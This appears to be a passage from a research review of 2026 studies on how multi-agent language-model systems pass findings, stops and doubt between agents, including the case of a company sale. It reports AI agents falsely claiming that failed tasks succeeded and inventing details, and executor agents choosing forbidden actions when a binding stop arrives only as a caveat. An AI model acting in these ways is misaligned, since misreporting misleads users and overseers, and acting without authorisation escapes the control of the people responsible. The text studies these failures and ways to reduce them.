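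Zhu and colleagues wrote 100 tasks in which a tool had already failed, such as a missing attachment or a program that crashed before running its tests. The model saw the request and the failure, and only had to write the reply to the user. Six models answered every task twice under each of three policies, which gave 1,200 replies per policy. The policies were a baseline, which asked for an accurate and helpful reply; a transparency instruction, which also prohibited unsupported claims and asked the model to disclose the limitation; and the evidence contract.

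People then scored all the replies. A false success is an unsupported claim that an action or task succeeded. A fabricated detail is specific content, such as a number or quotation, that the model had no evidence for.

| Share of 1,200 replies | Baseline | Transparency instruction | Evidence contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| False success | 22.8% | 9.3% | 0.8% |
| Fabricated detail | 28.3% | 14.3% | 0.8% |
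| Useful reply | 74.9% | 89.2% | 98.8% |

The effect of the transparency instruction varied widely between models. It cut the rate of false success from 34% to 3% for Claude Sonnet 5, but only from 26.5% to 20.5% for Nemotron Super 3. With the contract, no model's rate exceeded 2%. Stojanovska and colleagues also found uneven effects from an instruction to report unopened pages, which helped one model and hurt another.

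A fifth of the tasks required a choice between set answers. On these, the first three models that Zhu and colleagues tested falsely claimed success 85% of the time at baseline, which accounts for about 60% of those models' false successes. On neutral tasks the rate was already near zero. Guo and colleagues likewise found fewer false reports when they stopped requiring a fixed answer format. The contract may therefore work largely by giving the agent a place to report failure, but its wording, rules and layout all changed together, so Zhu and colleagues can't say which of them mattered.

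The near-perfect scores also come from favourable conditions. Every task contained a failure, so the test can't show whether the template leads agents to report problems when a tool has worked properly. The failure was in plain view, whereas an agent in a long task might miss it. The scorers could often recognise the contract from its layout, and Zhu and colleagues don't report checking how closely two scorers would agree. In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) later tested the contract on agents that had acted without permission. It helped some models, did little for others and made one worse.

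Zhu and colleagues tested single agents writing to a user, with no contradictory evidence in the tasks. The template would probably help with the unopened sheet, but it would help less with the count of 340, because the billing worker could fill in all four fields truthfully and still not think the count worth listing as evidence. Adding a field for contradictions wouldn't solve this, since the worker hasn't seen the presentation that the count contradicts.

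### Which part of the message changes the next step

Sun and colleagues tested the parts of a message separately. They took 64 handoffs, nearly all of which presented a binding stop as a caveat, and added different combinations of four pieces of information: that the action must stop, what requirement was missing, who could approve it and what to do in the meantime. Two versions of the executor then acted on each handoff, for 128 runs per combination.

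| Added to the handoff | Executor recognised the stop | Executor chose the forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.2% | 85.2% |
| All four pieces | 99.2% | 0% |
| All except the explicit stop | 40.6% | 7.0% |
| All except one of the other three | 90.6% to 92.2% | 0% |

In a related test, executors chose the forbidden action 81% of the time with no addition and 73% of the time when only the missing requirement was added. When only the explicit stop was added, they never chose it. That result is partly due to the executors' instructions, under which a caveat alone didn't block an action.

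Changing the recipient's instructions worked almost as well. When Sun and colleagues told executors to check for authorisation, forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6%, although the handoffs were as damaged as before. But any later agent without that instruction would still receive the damaged version.

*Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) found that explicit wording also mattered in handoffs containing private information. GPT-5-mini revealed a sensitive fact in 35 of 48 replies when the handoff included only an instruction to "use discretion" about it, but in 2 of 48 when the handoff included a statement that the fact was confidential. Two other models showed the same pattern. A softened finding may likewise have little effect on a lead's decision.

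### Copying a list and choosing from a document

Zeng's strong model passed on nearly every fact six times in a row. In the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, workers left out one or both figures for 65% of the conflicting pairs they had read, after a single handoff. These results are compatible because the agents had different jobs. Zeng's agents had a short message, room to repeat all of it and an instruction that made every fact important. A worker with a folder of documents has to leave out almost everything it reads, and nobody has told it which number the lead will need. Zeng similarly attributes the heavy losses in some other studies to agents having to transform the content instead of copying it.

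*Facts Without Rules* covers a case between these extremes, in which agents shorten an already short text. Wang, Goyal and colleagues had agents summarise invented office conversations for another agent. Each conversation contained facts the next agent needed, such as times and decisions, and phrases limiting how to use or trust them, such as "not confirmed" or "for the coordinator only". When summaries were limited to 25 words, three models kept at least 92% of the needed facts intact and dropped none entirely, but they dropped between 25% and 39% of the limiting phrases.

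With more room, both kinds of information survived much better. On a scale where 1 means everything survived intact, the limiting phrases scored between 0.88 and 0.95 before the researchers imposed hard word limits, and between 0.56 and 0.69 at 25 words. The facts scored at least 0.97 throughout. A precision check that covered only names, dates and amounts would therefore have passed many summaries that had lost their limiting phrases.

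Telling the models what to prioritise worked less reliably than allowing longer messages. When Wang, Goyal and colleagues labelled the limiting phrases as instructions instead of context, the score changed by no more than 0.07 in either direction. A stronger request to keep the phrases raised the score by about 0.13 for Qwen3-32B but didn't reliably help DeepSeek-R1-32B. Role instructions can work better, as the obligation prompt did for limitations in committee reports, but those agents had no 25-word limit. Under Zeng's precision instruction, agents don't have to prioritise because they are told to include everything, which is possible only when everything fits in the message.

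Aiming only for short messages is therefore risky. *What Should Agents Say?* (2026) compared five ways of passing work between agents, including a brief summary and the conclusion alone, and found that none consistently worked well, partly because a short message can leave out what the next agent needs. Zeng's agents also had the advantage of being given their facts, whereas the agents in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) had to work out the rules they passed on.

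In the company sale, a precision instruction would be most useful once the billing worker's report includes the figure 340, because the lead could then include it and its source in the advice. The worker would need a different instruction to put the figure in the report, such as "give every customer count you find and say where it comes from". To write that instruction, the lead would have to know that customer counts matter, but not that they conflict.

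Researchers could test this directly by hiding Zeng's twelve facts in a long folder of documents and comparing three instructions: report what is important, report every fact, and report every fact of certain named kinds. If recall were low with the first two and high with the third, the agents' main problem would be not knowing what to look for. If recall stayed low with all three, the agents would be missing or losing the facts even when they knew what the lead wanted.

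## Tests of system design

An agent following an instruction can only use what is in its context, so designers may achieve more by changing what reaches the agent than by instructing it. None of the experiments below planted a contradiction and counted how often agents passed it on, so their evidence on contradictory findings is indirect.

### Notes from notes, notes from the record

In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, agents played 56 small text games with hidden rules. One game shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps indicate how to set the dials by whether they are off, dim, bright or blinking, but nothing on the screen explains this. An agent scores from 0 to 5 in each round, or "life". The starting position changes between lives, so an agent can reuse the rules but not a memorised route. The rules fit in a 300-character note, and models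 given such a note by the designer averaged at least 4.6, while no model averaged more than 2.2 without help.

The experiment compares a single agent, which plays eight lives and remembers them all, with a chain of eight agents that play one life each. Each agent in the chain leaves a 300-character note for the next. All six models did worse in the chain. In eight lives, the chain got about as far as the single agent did in two and a half to four.

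Two more versions help explain the loss. The table shows GPT-6.1 Sol's average over the last four lives in the ten games where the chain hurt its performance most.

| What the next player has | What the writer of the note can read | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A 300-character note | The previous note and its own life | 1.65 |
| A 300-character note | The same, plus the full record of every earlier life | 3.47 |
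| The full record | No note | 4.29 |
| Its own memory (a single agent) | No note | 4.24 |

Changing agents did not in itself lower the score, since a new agent with the full record did as well as the original agent. Reducing the full record to one short note lowered the score by 0.82 points, and writing each note from the previous one lowered it by another 1.82. Access to the record therefore regained 70% of the total loss of 2.59 points. It regained 82% of the loss for GPT-6 Astra but only 40% for GPT-5.6 Terra, a weaker model.

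These shares may be too high, because the ten games were the ones where the chain had done worst compared with the single agent. Some of those poor results were probably due to bad luck, and any new run would have improved on them. Across all 56 games, GPT-6.1 Sol regained 0.39 of 0.64 points (61%), with a 95% interval of 0.15 to 0.64 points for the gain.

The proposed explanation is that agents drop observations they can't yet interpret. Suppose the first player sees a lamp blink shortly before its life ends. It can't tell whether the lamp mattered, so it uses its 300 characters to guess which button ended the game. Three lives later, another player sees the same lamp glow dimly with a different dial setting. Together, the two observations would suggest what the lamp means, but the first is no longer available. The same problem arises with the billing count of 340.

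The notes fit this explanation fairly well. With GPT-6.1 Sol, agents kept 89% of the correct facts from one note to the next but added only 14% of the missing ones. The chain also lost almost nothing in games that the single agent solved within two lives. But in the hardest games, about 65% of the text in the later notes described events from a single life, so the agents did pass on observations as well as conclusions, though evidently not enough of the useful observations.

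Telling agents to record what they couldn't explain didn't help. With that instruction and a 1,500-character limit, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 3.49, compared with 3.83 for an ordinary note of the same length. A longer limit helped a great deal, since the ordinary note had scored 1.65 at 300 characters. For all three models tested, long notes written from other notes did about as well as short notes written from the record, so longer notes are a reasonable alternative for a system that can't keep the record.

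Keeping the record takes storage, and the agent writing the next note has to read it. Eight short games are easy to reread, but a company's files may not fit in one context. Keeping the workers' full reports instead would take less storage and reading. A lead that updates its summary after each report could then write each update from all the reports so far, though this wouldn't recover a count that no worker had reported.

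### Forwarding the evidence itself

*Neuro-Inspired Inhibitory Message Passing for Accurate and Token-Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Siboni, Springer and Rostami, 2026) changes what the system delivers to each agent. In its example, several agents diagnose a patient with chest pain. They all have a chart that suggests a heart attack. Only one has a normal blood test for heart damage, and another has blood pressure readings that differ between the arms. Together, these results point to a tear in the aorta. In an ordinary discussion, most messages repeat the chart and give heart attack as the diagnosis.

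Siboni and colleagues put a router, a simple program, between the agents. When a message repeats one of its sender's evidence sentences, the router forwards the original sentence and discards the rest of the message, including the sender's reasoning and answer. Each recipient gets a sentence at most once per round, and only if it doesn't already have it:

inbox(i) = (C₁ ∪ C₂ ∪ …) \ Fᵢ

Here C₁, C₂ and so on are the sets of evidence sentences that the other agents have mentioned so far, and Fᵢ is the evidence agent i started with. The router detects a repeated sentence by its rarer words, so it needs no language model.

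In groups of 4 to 32 peer agents, the router raised accuracy by 39 to 77 percentage points, depending on the model and the task, and reduced token use by 10% to 46%. The tasks included the hidden-profile tasks of Li, Naito and Shirado. In teams where a lead agent made the decision, accuracy was 5% or less with ordinary reports and 36% to 68% with the router.

Removing the senders' conclusions from forwarded evidence seems to make groups much more accurate. In groups of 16 working on hidden profiles, adding the senders' reasoning and answers to the forwarded evidence cut accuracy from 88% to 44% for one model and from 88% to 54% for another. A neutral paraphrase of the original sentences worked almost as well as the originals. But when the router forwarded the senders' own restatements, accuracy fell by 35 to 51 points. Most of those restatements came from agents that were arguing for a wrong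 answer at the time. March and Simon's concern that people pass on inferences instead of evidence seems to apply here.

The router needs a record of what each recipient already has. In most of the tests, the researchers handed out the evidence themselves, so this record was complete. A working system would have to log every passage each agent read. An imperfect record would still be useful, because a version that sent one copy of every mentioned sentence to everyone came within 6 to 15 points of the full router and used 13% to 16% more tokens.

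The router can forward a sentence only after an agent mentions it, which is a more serious limitation for contradictory evidence. If the billing worker never mentions 340, the lead won't receive it. The router would also discard a worker's warning that two months of invoices are missing, because no sentence in the records states this. It forwards false sentences as readily as true ones and can't withdraw them later. All the models ran with extended reasoning turned off, which may have made them easier to sway with repeated wrong answers.

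Agents may also fail to use evidence that reaches them. In teams with one decision-maker, the lead's final inbox contained 81% to 91% of the evidence held by single agents, yet these teams were still 16 to 45 points less accurate than groups of equals that voted.

### Isolated searches and a shared board

Agents that see one another's findings early may settle on the first plausible answer. In *ArcticSwarm*, Yoon, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to delay this in a system that answers difficult questions by searching documents. All the agents post findings to a shared board, but a lead agent decides for each task whether the agent working on it may read the board. An agent that can't read the board is less likely to be steered by the others' candidate answers. Separately, agents review each candidate answer, and a challenge can reopen the search.

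Yoon and colleagues removed each feature separately and ran every version three times on 830 questions with Qwen 3.5-27B.

| Version | Correct answers | Tokens relative to full system |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 82.6% | 1.00 |
| All agents can read the board | 78.8% | 0.94 |
| No candidate checks | 76.6% | 0.23 |
| Neither feature | 74.5% | 0.20 |

These comparisons separate the effect of isolation from that of the rest of the design. Isolation added 3.8 points when the system also checked candidates and 2.1 points when it didn't, and it used few extra tokens. Checking candidates added more points but roughly quadrupled the number of tokens.

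The gain seems to come from teams dropping a wrong first candidate more often. When the first candidate on the board was wrong, teams kept it in 22.3% of runs with isolation and 32.2% without. The isolation was incomplete because the instructions for 14.8% of the isolated search tasks named a candidate already on the board.

Yoon and colleagues measured answer accuracy, not whether contradictory evidence reached the lead agent. Their most relevant test used SEAL-0, a set of 111 questions with noisy or conflicting search results. The full system answered 51.4% correctly, compared with 44.1% for the version with neither feature. The difference is eight questions in a single run, and the test doesn't show how much of it was due to isolation.

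Isolating workers could keep them from discarding contradictory evidence, but it could also keep them from noticing the contradiction. A billing worker that hasn't seen the figure of 400 can't dismiss 340 as a mistake for conflicting with it, but it can't report the conflict either. In the earlier case of the two file sizes, an agent found the contradiction because it could search the others' messages. It might therefore be best for workers to report independently first and then compare findings, but the ArcticSwarm tests don't establish this for contradictions.

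### The power to demand revision

In many systems, the lead can also send a report back for revision. Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026, *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*) tested this with reports on 43 gaming laptops, based on product listings and customer reviews. Two teams with the same roles and models wrote about each laptop. In one, a manager agent could require revisions up to twice per run, while in the other it could only comment. The manager that could require revisions also read all the team's work, while the other saw only the latest piece, so authority wasn't the only difference.

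Reports from the teams whose manager could demand revisions contained 53% more hedging words, such as "may" and "could" (5.03 against 3.30 per 1,000 words). The reports averaged about 1,040 words, so this is about two extra hedging words per report. The gap appeared only after the first draft. In the 31 runs with a rewrite, the second draft had 1.95 more hedging words per 1,000 than the first, although the typical rewrite kept 88% of the first draft's text.

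Giving managers the power to demand revisions used 51.5% more tokens and took 34.3% longer, with no measured benefit. Language model judges rated reports from teams without this power slightly more useful (4.72 against 4.62 out of 5) and slightly clearer. Two human raters preferred those reports in 21 of 39 choices, which is close to an even split. Technical specifications were almost always correct in both sets of reports, so managers had little to fix.

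Agachan and colleagues interpret the extra hedging as softening, because the writer kept its analysis but weakened the claims. The hedging could instead be better calibration, with wording that matched the strength of the evidence more closely. Some laptops had only five reviews, for which "the fan may be loud" could be a fairer summary than "the fan is loud". The judges' scores don't settle this, since a well-qualified claim can seem less clear or useful. Agachan and colleagues acknowledge that their word count can't distinguish the two explanations.

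The system already produces some of the information needed for a better test. A critic agent checks claims against the product data and reviews, and labels them verified, partial or unverified. Calibration would be a plausible explanation if the added hedges mostly fall on weakly supported claims, but softening is more likely if they fall equally often on verified ones. The labels are only a rough guide because they depend on how similar a claim is to the source text.

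Agachan and colleagues recommend requiring a revision only when a check fails or a section is missing, but they haven't tested this. In the company sale, the rule would favour a request such as "give the source of the customer count" over "make the report stronger".

### Ways of carrying uncertainty

Hedging is only one way for an agent to pass on doubt. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "confidence laundering" for an uncertain decision that looks reliable after a handoff because the recipient sees only the result. For example, an agent choosing between three search queries would send the same query whether it favoured that query by 95% to 3% and 2%, or by 36% to 34% and 30%.

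They had Qwen-1.5B, a very small model, answer questions with the help of web search, 20 times each. They grouped answers that meant the same thing and calculated the entropy of the groups:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If all 20 answers agree, H is 0, and if they split evenly between two answers, H is about 0.69. Questions with a high H counted as uncertain. A classifier then had to identify these questions from one of four handoffs:

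- the answer alone
- the answer with an uncertainty score
- the answer with a verbal description of the doubt
- the answer with data from the model's internal state, the numbers it computes while producing text

The classifier did best with the internal state, but this result depends on which score Shi and colleagues supplied and doesn't show that a score is inherently inadequate. The labels came from a single number, H, so a score equal to H would have identified the uncertain questions perfectly, although calculating it takes 20 runs per question.

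The recipient also only predicted uncertainty, so this comparison doesn't show whether an agent would make a better decision with the same information. Passing on an internal state requires access to the model's workings and a recipient that can use that state, which rules out many commercial models. People can't read the state directly, so a buyer would still need the doubt expressed in words.

For contradictory evidence, the reason for the doubt often matters more than its degree. If the lead agent learns that the count of 340 may exclude customers who pay through a reseller, it can ask for the missing accounts. It wouldn't know to ask for them from a low confidence score alone. None of the four handoffs would help if the billing worker were certain that the records list 340 but didn't report the count.

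### Recommended controls

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written at the Gradient Institute for the Australian government, recommends that organisations use four controls for failures of communication between agents. The evidence on whether these controls improve relay is uneven.

| Control | What it involves | Evidence on relay |
|---|---|---|
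| Structured handoffs | Agents fill in set fields instead of writing free text | Tested for copying facts (Zeng), reporting failures (Zhu and colleagues) and preserving stops (Sun and colleagues) |
| Explicit roles | Instructions state each agent's role at each stage | Partly tested, through the lists of duties that Xie and colleagues gave lead agents |
| Seeking clarification | Agents ask about gaps instead of guessing | Individual runs only, such as the PARSER lead that asked about each pilot |
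| Interpretation logging | The system records what each agent inferred from a message | No test of its effect on relay; mainly helps people trace a failure afterwards |

A template clearly helped agents report failures in Zhu and colleagues' tests, but the handoff format made little difference when a strong model copied facts in Zeng's. These results support a narrower claim than that of Reid and colleagues, who rank structured handoffs among the most valuable technical investments for multi-agent systems.

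Reid and colleagues illustrate the benefit with an invented travel booking. Given a free-text request, the booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and books a business-class flight from the wrong airport. When the request comes as a form instead, the agent finds the departure airport and cabin class blank and asks for them. The form works because its designer knew that every booking needs those two details. Likewise, a form for the company sale would include the count of 340 only if its designer expected customer counts to matter.
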